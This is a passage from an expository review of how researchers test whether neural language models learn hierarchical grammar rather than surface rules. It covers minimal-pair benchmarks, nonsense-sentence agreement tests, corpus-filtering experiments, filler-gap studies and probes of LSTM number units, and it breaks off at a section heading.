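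A surface rule is a serious alternative to grammar only if the training text would lead a model to learn it. The rules for agreement are more plausible by this standard. For Zorro's sentences with a prepositional phrase, the rule is to use a plural verb if the second word ends in "-s" and a singular verb otherwise. This version of the first-noun rule scored 98%, missing only irregular plurals such as "feet" and "children". Many English sentences begin with their subject, so a network could learn something similar from ordinary text. It could also learn the bigram "who is" this way.

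In BLiMP's two sets with attractors, the researchers' rules scored between 50% and 56%, little better than chance. One of these rules checks whether the number of words ending in "-s" is odd. A first-noun rule would have scored much higher, so a low score for one surface rule does not show that a test is free of surface cues.

### Sentences from linguists' own work

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset instead. It contains 519 types of sentence, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from a textbook by Adger, with eight plausible, hand-written sentences of each type. For example, "Melissa seems to be happy" contrasts with "Melissa seems that is happy". People rated each sentence separately on a numerical scale, so the ratings measure the size and direction of each contrast.

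On 2,391 minimal pairs from this dataset, a trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and nearly as well as RoBERTa, another transformer, which was trained on 10 million words. The dataset's more varied sentences did not give the neural models a clear advantage over the trigram model.

The comparison favoured the trigram model in some ways, though. It had learned from 100 million words of the British National Corpus, about 20 times as many as the original BabyBERTa. The researchers also corrected its scores for length and word frequency:

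corrected score = (log P(sentence) − sum of log word frequencies) ÷ number of words

If one sentence has a lower probability only because it contains a rare word, subtracting the word frequencies removes most of that disadvantage. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a collection of minimal pairs in Romanian, notes that such corrections can change test results. So the trigram model's success shows that many of the pairs do not require phrase structure, but BabyBERTa may still learn more than a trigram model would from the same text.

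A person or model that responds mainly to structure should give similar scores to all eight sentences of a type. On a standardised scale, people's average ratings varied by 0.288 within a type. The most consistent neural model varied by 0.451, and most of the others by more than 0.5, so the neural models seem to have depended more on particular words than people did. But consistency alone evidently cannot identify a model that has learned structure, because the trigram model was the closest to people without the correction, at 0.331, and the furthest from them with it, at 0.599.

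Hand-written sentences also have problems, because their labels don't always match people's judgments. The dataset marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as worse than "Sarah counted the change accurately", so a model loses a point if it doesn't prefer the second. But people rated the two almost identically, with averages of 1.21 and 1.23.

### Grammatical sentences without meaning

A model can match nouns with likely verbs even in natural, varied sentences, such as "People from the capital often eat pizza". In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this kind of clue by making the sentences meaningless, as Chomsky had done with "colorless green ideas".

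They began with sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text that linguists have analysed grammatically. Each sentence had two words that must agree, with at least three words between them. For every original, they made nine new versions by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random words of the same category and form. They kept function words such as "the" and "for". For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

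The researchers trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages and compared them with three simpler models: one that always chose the form more common in the training text, a 5-gram model, and an LSTM limited to five-word windows. For Italian, they also asked people to choose between the two forms. Each cell gives the percentage correct for the original sentences and then for the nonsense versions.

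| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common form | 54.6 / 54.1 | 65.9 / 42.5 | 67.8 / 63.1 | 60.2 / 54.0 |
| 5-gram model | 63.9 / 52.8 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 56.8 |
| LSTM with a five-word window | 81.8 / 78.0 | 70.2 / 58.2 | 90.9 / 77.5 | 91.5 / 85.7 |
| LSTM | 92.1 / 85.5 | 81.0 / 74.1 | 94.7 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |
| People | 94.5 / 88.4 | – | – | – |

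On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as choosing the more common form. The full LSTM was much more accurate. In Italian, its accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower on nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones, compared with a drop of 6.1 points for people. The LSTM therefore did not depend mainly on associations between particular nouns and verbs. This supports premise 2 much more strongly than a high score on ordinary sentences would.

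The limited LSTM easily beat the 5-gram model with nearly the same amount of context. On the Russian nonsense sentences, it scored within about three points of the full LSTM. Some of the test sentences contain clues close to the critical word. In an Italian phrase meaning "a useless but at least festive and youthful movie", "festive" already has the singular ending that "youthful" needs, so a network that had learned short sequences of categories could use "festive" to predict the ending. The English results give better evidence of a longer memory, since the full LSTM scored 74.1% on nonsense sentences and the limited one 58.2%, but they come from only 41 original sentences.

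Those English sentences contain two kinds of construction, and making the sentences nonsensical changed the LSTM's accuracy on them in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When a word such as "and" joined two verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score to ambiguous sentences like "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could also be a noun. Their replacement words were less ambiguous. Averaging over both constructions hides the large drop in the one that tests agreement between subject and verb.

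### The linear rules that nonsense leaves in place

Replacing the words in a sentence does not change the word order, so a linear rule that uses only word categories and number works on the nonsense version if it works on the original. In "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", for example, a model can still get the right answer by giving the second verb the same form as the first.

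Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, measured the effect of such rules in French. In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), the participle "acceptées" agrees with its object, "offres". An LSTM chose the correct number in 80.8% of 68,497 sentences and a transformer in 93.5%. With nonsense words, these scores fell only to 78.1% and 92.6%, which might suggest that both models had learned the structure.

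But the rule "agree with the last noun" was right 88.6% of the time, more often than the LSTM. In the example, the last noun is "directeurs", which is the wrong word but is also plural. The researchers tried three other rules: agree with the first noun, agree with the last word that shows number, and agree with whichever number is more common in the sentence so far. They then grouped the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer.

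| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32,311 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| Three | 13,222 | 84.0 | 95.1 |
| Two | 8,869 | 66.5 | 89.5 |
| One | 10,946 | 55.7 | 84.2 |
| None | 3,149 | 34.9 | 74.1 |

All four rules give the correct answer for nearly half the sentences, so a model can get those right by using any one of the rules, without knowing the structure. "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the number of offers that the director has accepted") belongs in the last row. Its first noun, its last noun and the auxiliary "a" are all singular, but the participle is plural. The LSTM got about a third of such sentences right, only slightly more than the 30.2% it got right when the researchers scrambled the preceding words.

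The LSTM struggled partly because it generally preferred singular forms. It chose correctly 96.4% of the time when the right form was singular, but only 51.6% when it was plural. Even so, its overall accuracy, with or without nonsense words, was a misleading measure of what it had learned. The transformer clearly did more than follow the four rules. It may still have followed a different linear rule, such as agreeing with the noun just before "que", which Li and colleagues mention but did not test.

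### Which verbs to test

Researchers usually test agreement with only a few verbs that they choose. Their choice can affect the result because models handle some verbs better than others, as Marvin and Linzen found with "is" and "swims".

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, distinguish two questions. One is whether a model can choose the right form of any verb, however odd the verb would be in that sentence. The other is whether the verbs that the model would actually produce have the right form. Suppose that English had only two verbs, "be" and "exist", and that a model gave these probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet":

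| | Correct form | Incorrect form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

A test that includes only "be" gives the model 100%. Counting both verbs equally gives 50%, because the model prefers the wrong form of "exist". To answer the second question, add up the probabilities of the correct forms and divide by the total for all forms:

(0.6 + 0.1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7

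If the model wrote the next word at random according to its own probabilities, the verb would have the right form 70% of the time.

Newman and colleagues applied both measures to four transformers, using existing templates and a list of up to 1,265 verbs. These are the percentages for the largest version of GPT-2:

| Sentences | Original verbs | All verbs, counted equally | All verbs, weighted by probability |
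|---|---|---|---|
| The author laughs | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| The bankers knew the officer smiles | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Agreement sentences from BLiMP | 91 | 75 | 82 |

The original verbs made GPT-2 look more consistent than it was. All four models generally did better on verbs to which they assigned high probability, and scores fell by as much as 40% on unlikely ones. In sentences with relative clauses, BERT chose the right form for over 94% of the verbs when the researchers excluded only the least likely ones, but for below 80% of those at the very bottom of its probability distribution.

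A model could follow the hierarchical rule perfectly and still make mistakes with a verb it had rarely seen, because it also needs to know which form is singular. This result is therefore not clear evidence against an abstract rule, even though such a rule should apply to every verb. Some apparent errors may also be grammatical. After "The officer", GPT-2 might give "experience" a high probability because the sentence could continue "The officer experience is overwhelming". That doesn't explain the 20-point drop on the sentences with "near the parents", where other words separate the subject from the verb.

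The choice of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. The original test filled the gap in "The senators that the skater … are young" with forms of "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave the incorrect "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the verbs it ranked as most likely were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", all correctly singular.

### Building a better test

Each of these problems suggests a way to design a test that avoids it.

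| Problem | Design rule |
|---|---|
| One word pair, such as "who is", occurs in every correct sentence | Vary the auxiliary and the type of relative clause, and use an n-gram model to find the pairs that decide the result |
| The subject is next to the verb | Report these sentences separately from those with attractors |
| The subject is always the first noun | Include sentences such as "In the drawer the keys to the cabinet are" |
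| Length or the position of a word reveals the answer | Balance both, and use several templates for each construction |
| Particular nouns and verbs go together | Test each sentence again with random words of the same category and form |
| Several linear rules give the right answer | Sort the sentences by how many rules succeed, and report the score where none does |
| The model prefers one form of the verb | Test every verb after both singular and plural subjects |
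| The researchers' verbs are unusually easy or hard | Use hundreds of verbs, and compare likely verbs with unlikely ones |

Some of these rules conflict. Choosing words at random removes associations but also produces sentences that nobody would write, such as "the lie on the foot is flat" in Zorro and "Sam ran around some glaciers" in BLiMP. The BLiMP paper argues that both sentences in a pair are equally strange, so the strangeness should cancel out. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that implausible meaning might affect the grammatical and ungrammatical versions differently. They cite evidence from Sprouse and colleagues that implausibility may influence people's judgments even when they only have to choose the better of two sentences.

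Some of the Italian nonsense sentences are ambiguous because their meaning doesn't show which noun an adjective describes, as it would in a normal sentence. One of them translates word for word as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian". In the original structure, the adjective describes the first noun, so it should be singular. Both people and the LSTM preferred the plural, which is also grammatical if the rules are pedestrian. In sentences with this structure, replacing the words lowered people's accuracy from 91.5% to 79.4%, and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 76.9%. Without the human scores, the LSTM's drop would look like a failure to learn agreement, but much of it probably comes from the ambiguity.

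Several recent collections avoid nonsense sentences. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) creates agreement errors in natural sentences from treebanks, which gives more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. *BLiMPPI* also uses natural sentences, partly because they have more varied words and structures than templates do. *BLiMP-RO* has pairs written by hand, but only about ten for each construction, so a single pair can change a score by ten percentage points. However, natural sentences bring back the associations between words that random words remove, and they seldom contain the structures for which linear and hierarchical rules give different results.

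Researchers can test both models and people on matched natural and nonsense sentences, as Gulordava and colleagues did in Italian. If people and the network lose about the same amount of accuracy on nonsense, the nonsense sentences are probably harder or more ambiguous. If the network loses much more, that suggests it was relying on associations between words.

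## Generalising to words and constructions absent from training

Balancing test sentences carefully does not control for what was in a network's training text. A network trained on much of Wikipedia may choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" because it follows a rule, or because it has stored pieces of many similar sentences. Researchers can separate these explanations better if they also control the training text. They can remove every example of a construction, pick out words that occur only two or three times, or add examples, and then test the network on cases absent from that text.

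A recurrent network differs from an n-gram model trained on the same text in several ways, any of which could explain its advantage. Another test is to remove all examples of a construction from the training text and train the same kind of network on the rest. If the network still assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence than to the incorrect one, it cannot be relying on stored copies of that construction, however long its memory is.

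Suppose a network scores 90% on a construction after training on the full text, 80% after researchers remove all examples of it, and 88% after they instead remove the same number of random sentences. Removing the examples rather than random sentences then lowers the score by eight points, and the remaining 80% must come from other sentences. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) applies a distinction from research on child language. Examples of a construction are direct evidence, and sentences from which a learner has to infer that the construction is possible are indirect evidence.

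However, indirect evidence need not be abstract. Removing "a beautiful five days" from a text leaves many instances of "a beautiful" and "five days", and a network might join the two without any knowledge of phrases.

### Words that occur only twice

Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (*Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, 2020) tested how much a network learns about a word from a few examples. They trained their models on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. This is very little text for a neural network, but linguists had analysed all of it by hand, so the researchers knew how often each word occurred and in which constructions.

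They compared a 5-gram model and an LSTM with two models that also learned from the linguists' analyses. One was a recurrent neural network grammar, which Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) describe in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word or closes a phrase. When it closes a phrase, it combines the contents into a single list of numbers, so a long subject such as "the petitions near the old investment" becomes one unit next to the verb. The other, the ActionLSTM, predicts the same steps but never combines a phrase into a unit.

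The researchers sorted words into eight groups by how often they occurred in training, from words that occurred twice to words that occurred 50 to 100 times. To test agreement, they chose 20 singular and 20 plural nouns from each group and put each noun into 20 pairs of sentences, such as "The president is" and "The president are".

They then put the verb first, as in "Is the president" and "Are the president", and tested whether a network gave the noun a higher probability after the verb that matches it. They left out every noun that had occurred in such a question in training, so to succeed, a network had to apply what it had learned about a noun's number from statements to questions. This is close to the "dax" test of a single concept of number.

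A similar test used 56 verbs that occurred in training only in the active voice. "Cure" needs an object, so "The doctor was cured yesterday" is grammatical and "The doctor cured yesterday" is not. "Arrive" cannot take an object, so the pattern reverses. The table shows in how many of the eight groups each model did significantly better than chance.

| Test | 5-gram | LSTM | ActionLSTM | Recurrent neural network grammar |
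|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president is | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The petitions near the old investment are | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Is the president (noun never in a question) | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| The doctor was cured (verb never in the passive) | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, with three adverbs before the verb | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The LSTM carried a noun's number over to questions even when the noun had appeared only twice in training. It could not have learned the number from spelling, because it treated each word as a single symbol and had no access to the final "-s". Stored word sequences are an unlikely explanation, since the 5-gram model could have used them but did not beat chance in any group. That counts against the least abstract of the five hypotheses, at least on this test.

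Sequences of word categories can still explain this result. The network might group "hearings" with other plural nouns because of the words around it, and have learned from more common nouns that this group often follows "are the". Neither step requires it to represent phrases. The LSTM's other results fit this explanation well, because it beat chance in only one group when a prepositional phrase separated the noun from the verb. It seems to have learned a concept of number that works in both directions without learning which noun is the subject.

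The counts in the table also make the effects look stronger than they were. With about 800 pairs in a group, 54% correct is enough for a significant result, and no model reached 70% on the questions. In the passive test, the groups with the most frequent verbs contained no verbs like "cure", so a model could have achieved a significant result in those groups through a general preference for active sentences.

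One of the LSTM's errors shows how closely it followed surface forms. In active sentences such as "The doctor cured the patient today", it was less accurate with more frequent verbs. Wilcox and colleagues found that these verbs occurred more often in the passive, as in "the patient was cured", where no object follows. The LSTM apparently learned that "cured" often has no object, without distinguishing the active from the passive. The models with grammatical supervision did better on verbs with many passive uses.

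Supervision did not help everywhere, as the ActionLSTM did worse than the plain LSTM on simple questions. But in the 2019 study, which used almost the same text, both supervised models linked "who" to the gap in "The policeman who the criminal shot with his gun shocked the jury", and did not wrongly link it to a missing object after "shocked". The LSTM showed no link in either place. The supervised models' labels marked phrases but did not connect "who" with the gap, so the models had to learn that connection themselves. A million words evidently contained enough evidence for models trained with phrase labels to learn it, but not for this LSTM.

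### A beautiful five days

A rare word still occurs in common constructions. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, instead removed a whole construction from the training data. The construction puts a singular article before a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days", which is grammatical even though English normally allows "five beautiful days" but not "a days".

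They trained transformers on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child might meet, and found 2,448 examples of the construction in 11.5 million utterances. They then tested the transformers on 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To get one right, a model had to score it above four faulty versions:

- a five beautiful days
- beautiful five days
- a five days
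- a beautiful days

The scores were corrected for length and word frequency. Random guessing on each comparison would get all four right 6.25% of the time.

Transformers trained on text that included the construction got about 70% right, and those trained on the text with it removed still got 47%. A 2-gram and a 4-gram model, both trained on the full text, scored 0%.

This n-gram control is more informative than many of the earlier ones because "a beautiful five days" is only four words long and fits in the 4-gram model's window, so the model's failure was not due to a word being out of reach. A score below chance also means that its counts favoured at least one of the faulty versions every time. But a model that counted sequences of categories instead of words might have done better.

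The search may have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 cases in a final sample that the researchers checked by hand. To be safe, they assumed that it had missed 300. They trained new transformers on text in which 300 of the examples had a scrambled order, such as "five beautiful a days", and the others were unchanged. These transformers hardly improved on the scrambled order, which suggests that 300 missed examples could not explain the score of 47%.

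The scrambled order was hard to learn even when it replaced every example of the real construction. Transformers trained on text with phrases like "five beautiful a days" in place of phrases like "a beautiful five days" scored about 37% on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real one, which was absent from their training text. So the rest of English must contain something that supports the real order but not the scrambled one.

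Misra and Mahowald looked for it by removing related material as well, and measuring how much the score of the correct phrase fell:

- Removing "the beautiful five days" and similar phrases, which occurred 15,781 times, made almost no difference.
- Removing phrases like "a few days", or all phrases that treat a quantity as singular, including "five miles is a long way", lowered the score substantially.
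- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do. Removing enough text to make the two equally common also lowered the score substantially.
- Removing the same amount of random text had a smaller effect.

The 4-gram model responded only to the change in how often adjectives and numerals follow "a", so that part of the transformers' success may come from short word sequences, such as "a beautiful" being more common than "a five". Word sequences explain the influence of "a few days" less easily, because "few" and "five" are different words, which the transformers must have treated as similar in some way.

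This is abstraction, but perhaps not very structural abstraction. "A few days" already has an article, a quantity and a plural noun in the right order. A network could learn that order as a sequence of categories, learn separately that adjectives often follow "a", and combine the two. The paper concludes more cautiously that a general learner can acquire a rare construction partly from more common ones.

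The transformers also learned some of the construction's limits. People accept "a hefty five pages" more readily than "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the group. Transformers trained without any examples of the construction showed the same preference. Word order alone cannot explain this, since both phrases have the same parts of speech in the same order, but associations between adjectives and quantities might explain it.

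The researchers kept half of the examples in the training data, choosing either those with many different words in the open positions or those that repeated the same few. The more varied half generally led to higher scores on new examples, except when only the numerals varied. A network that merely stored phrases would not be expected to generalise better from varied examples than from repetitive ones.

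### Finding the indirect evidence

In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues tested 15 areas of grammar. For each area, they removed sentences containing the relevant constructions from Wikipedia text and trained LSTMs and transformers on the rest. The transformers had lower perplexity, but both did about equally well on the grammar tests. Removing the examples usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The study provides useful evidence about recurrent networks because most of the newer removal experiments used only transformers.

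The filters for passives, plurals and agreement between a noun and words like "this" removed the construction only when it contained words from the test. A network could still learn from "these books" and extend the pattern to "these sketches". Success in those cases shows that the network can generalise a construction to new words, but not that it can learn the construction without seeing examples of it.

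In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same corpus and the same 15 areas to find out which of the remaining sentences lead models to prefer the correct forms. They trained five transformers and measured each one's preference for the correct sentence in a pair as the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. Without assuming which training sentences should matter, they then estimated how these preferences would change if the transformer gave slightly more weight to a particular one. A sentence gets a high influence score if adjusting the transformer to predict it better would also strengthen the preferences, especially on pairs where the transformer is unsure or wrong.

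For each area, the researchers set aside the direct evidence, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained new transformers without them. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences hurt performance more than removing the random ones in all 15 areas and for all five transformers. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

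The influential sentences resembled the test much more in structure than in vocabulary. Their vocabulary was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test's as that of random sentences, and removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary hurt performance less than removing the influential ones. In the 11 areas where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

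In one example of this similarity, the test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence with "itself". An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching reflexive but no clause between them. A network could learn from it that reflexives match their subjects. It could equally learn that "themselves" tends to follow plural nouns. That would be enough to choose correctly here only if the network also gave more weight to the plural "patients" than to the singular "couch". The vocabulary measure compares single words, so a low score does not rule out shared sequences of categories.

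Some high scores also fell sharply. The transformers scored 82% on sentences where "only" makes a word like "ever" acceptable, but the extra loss there was 42 points. Across the 15 areas, the networks lost most where they had initially been least accurate. Dai and colleagues suggest that weakly learned areas depend on a small set of sentences or on fragile surface regularities. Their filters were deliberately strict, but they did not check by hand how many direct examples remained.

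The best sign of abstraction in this study is that related areas shared evidence. Two areas from the same broad category, such as two kinds of agreement, shared 11.7% of their influential sentences, compared with 5.8% for unrelated areas. Removing the evidence for one area lowered accuracy on related areas by an average of 2.2 points, and on unrelated ones by 0.4. The sharing is modest, since removing an area's own evidence typically lowered its accuracy by 11.4 points.

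### Questions in speech to children

Ordinary text contains few direct examples of some constructions, so researchers don't have to remove them from the training data. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words of speech to children and tested them on yes-or-no questions. Nearly all such questions in that speech fit both the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" and the hierarchical rule "move the main auxiliary".

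A bigram model had passed a test of this kind when choosing between only two questions, so the researchers used six. They made these from "The dog who has seen a boy did try" by putting either "has" or "did" at the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from its original position. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second least popular choice for both types of network. Both most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which differs only in its first word, so the networks had failed to connect "did" at the beginning with the form of "try" at the end. The two options in which "did" is always the main auxiliary, the correct question and the ungrammatical "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", made up only 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers'.

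The same networks predicted text better than a 5-gram model. Both types had perplexities of about 20, compared with 24.4 for the 5-gram model. They also did well on many of the minimal pairs in Zorro. A network can therefore predict text better than an n-gram model without learning hierarchical rules, at least for this construction.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same kind of speech. On ordinary new examples, the networks chose the first word correctly almost every time. When the first auxiliary was not the main one, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Their choices also depended on the particular words, and with some pairs of auxiliaries they usually picked the same word wherever it stood. First training the networks to predict words helped the LSTMs a little and made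 the transformers slightly worse.

Yedetore and colleagues point out that failing their test is more informative than passing it would be. A network that fails has not learned the rule, but one that passes could have used another shortcut, such as moving the last auxiliary. But the failure only shows what these networks learned from this text. Networks trained on much larger amounts of internet text have done well on tests of yes-or-no questions, although those studies also used different designs and tasks.

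### Adding examples of filler-gap constructions

LSTMs had learned that "who" makes a later gap more likely and that some phrases do not allow one. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested exceptions in which a second gap makes the first one acceptable. Underscores mark the gaps:

- I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon.
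- *I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon.
- *I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon.

Linguists call the pattern in the first pair a parasitic gap and the one in the second pair across-the-board movement. The researchers tested seven models with thousands of such sentences. In direct comparisons, the models usually preferred the ungrammatical version, except for GPT-3 on across-the-board movement. GPT-3 chose the grammatical version 71.6% of the time there and 40.9% of the time on parasitic gaps. The highest scores among the other six models were 30.1% on across-the-board movement and 18.1% on parasitic gaps.

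These comparisons are harsh because "you" is a common word after "annoy" and "soon" is not, so the researchers also tested whether "who" made the gap relatively more likely than "that" did, as in the four-sentence filler-gap design. Nearly all the scores rose, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, a similar model, did convincingly well. The researchers estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on about as much language as a child would hear in 10,000 years.

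Lan and colleagues tested whether the smaller models failed because of their design or their training text by retraining a transformer on Wikipedia with 200 extra grammatical sentences, half of them with gaps. The added sentences, such as "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today", were simpler than the test sentences. The table gives the percentage correct before and after.

| Construction | Direct comparison | Relative to "that" |
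|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board movement | 13.7 → 35.8 | 56.7 → 97.2 |
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3 → 5.3 | 14.4 → 65.5 |

The researchers take this as tentative evidence that ordinary text gives a general learner too little information to acquire these patterns, which would support the case for inborn knowledge. Their result does show that the transformer could learn more from better examples. But they trained only one network on the enriched text, and they acknowledge that a model could pass the relative test by making "soon" more likely and "you" less likely anywhere after "who". The extra sentences would encourage this. Scores on the direct comparison improved much less, particularly for parasitic gaps, so the high relative scores are weak evidence that the network learned the structure.

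A network with an abstract rule should also carry what it learns from one filler-gap construction over to others. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with the LSTM design and Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues had used. They compared four constructions:

- Embedded question: I know what Mary bought __ today.
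- Cleft: It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today.
- Topicalisation: These snacks, Mary bought __ today.
- Tough-movement: These snacks are tough to buy __ here.

These constructions look different, but linguists usually analyse them as the same kind of dependency, subject to the same island constraints. Before any extra training, the LSTM linked fillers and gaps in all of them except topicalisation. The researchers then retrained it from scratch with 864 additional sentences. Half were clefts with a gap, and half were sentences like "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today", which resemble clefts but have no gap.

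The network did not learn topicalisation from the extra clefts, and its scores for the other constructions in simple sentences were nearly unchanged. Embedded questions went from −0.91 to −0.95 and tough-movement from −1.89 to −1.88 on the researchers' scale, where more negative numbers mean a stronger link between filler and gap.

The effects on islands were mixed. In clefts, the network became somewhat better at ruling out a gap inside a relative clause, as in the ungrammatical "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried today". In embedded questions, the filler's effect on how strongly the network predicted a gap inside the island fell to about zero, as it should, but this test had few sentences. The network got worse at tough-movement, where the filler now affected the prediction of a gap about as much inside an island as outside one.

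Howitt and colleagues conclude that the LSTM learns each construction separately, from sentences that look like it, and has no shared representation of filler-gap dependencies. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their priming experiment, but many of their sentences shared the opening of a question. The newer experiment is a stricter test because its constructions have less surface material in common.

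This test of transfer is not decisive, because the extra sentences taught the network little about even their own construction. The score for simple clefts moved only from −0.95 to −1.02, so there was hardly any improvement to carry over. Adding 864 topicalised and matching sentences instead taught the network to predict a gap after a filler, but it still did not treat an object in the gap's place as improbable. A clearer test would add enough varied examples for the network to master topicalisation, then check whether it needed fewer examples to learn the next construction.

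## Evidence from inside the network

The LSTM that learned so little from extra clefts might have had a separate mechanism for each filler-gap construction, or one shared mechanism that the new sentences hardly changed. Its predictions are compatible with both. Every behavioural test has this problem, since a network that gives all the right answers might still be using a linear rule that nobody has thought to test for. But researchers can also look inside a network, where they can record every number in its state after each word and change any of them.

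### Readable and used information

One method is to train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from the network's state alone, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the state contains that information. The other method is to set part of the state to zero, or replace it with values from another sentence, and check whether the network's predictions change.

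A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose a state contains two values, *x* and *y*, both of which are 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and that the network chooses between "are" and "is" as follows:

preference for "are" = 3*x* + 0*y*

A probe could read the subject's number perfectly from either *x* or *y*, but the network uses only *x*. Setting *y* to zero would change no predictions, while setting *x* to zero would remove the preference.

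Interventions can mislead too. Setting values to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, so its predictions may get worse for reasons unrelated to grammar. The result is more convincing if removing the same amount at random does little harm, or if the damage is limited to sentences where the removed information should matter.

### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used both methods in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) to study the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. The network has two layers of 650 units, each with its own memory value and gates. The researchers set the 1,300 units to zero one at a time and tested the network's agreement each time, on 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

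Only two units consistently brought accuracy on the hard sentences down to around chance when removed. Removing one affected sentences with plural subjects, and removing the other affected those with singular subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Full network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
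|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
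| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Without the plural unit, the network could no longer retain a plural subject's number while processing "near the car". It still handled singular subjects and got "the boys greet" right, which rules out a general breakdown.

The gates explain how the units do this. In an LSTM, each unit updates its memory with the formula

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new content

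where *f* and *i* are two of its gates. As an illustration, suppose a unit stores −1 for a singular subject and "cars" offers new content of 1. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the memory stays at −1. If *f* is 0.2 and *i* is 0.8, it becomes 0.6, and the attractor has overwritten the subject. In both number units, *i* rose when the relevant kind of subject appeared and then fell to nearly zero, while *f* stayed high until the verb.

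If the network follows a hierarchical rule, whatever sets these gates must depend on the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict how many phrases were open at each word, using sentences chosen so that this number did not simply increase with the word's position. The probe explained 85% of the variance. Unit 1150, one of the units the probe relied on most, became more active between the subject and its verb, and its activity dropped sharply after the verb. This happened even when a relative clause with its own verb separated the two.

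Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. When it is active, these connections push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0, so the number units keep their contents and ignore new nouns. The researchers concluded that superficial rules cannot entirely explain the network's agreement.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units and comes mainly from its activity and connections. Removing all the units that the probe weighted heavily reduced accuracy on sentences with attractors more than removing random sets of the same size did, although one comparison narrowly missed significance. But if the number units depended completely on unit 1150, removing it alone should consistently reduce accuracy to chance, and in the search through single units it did not.

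### A recent-noun rule in the same network

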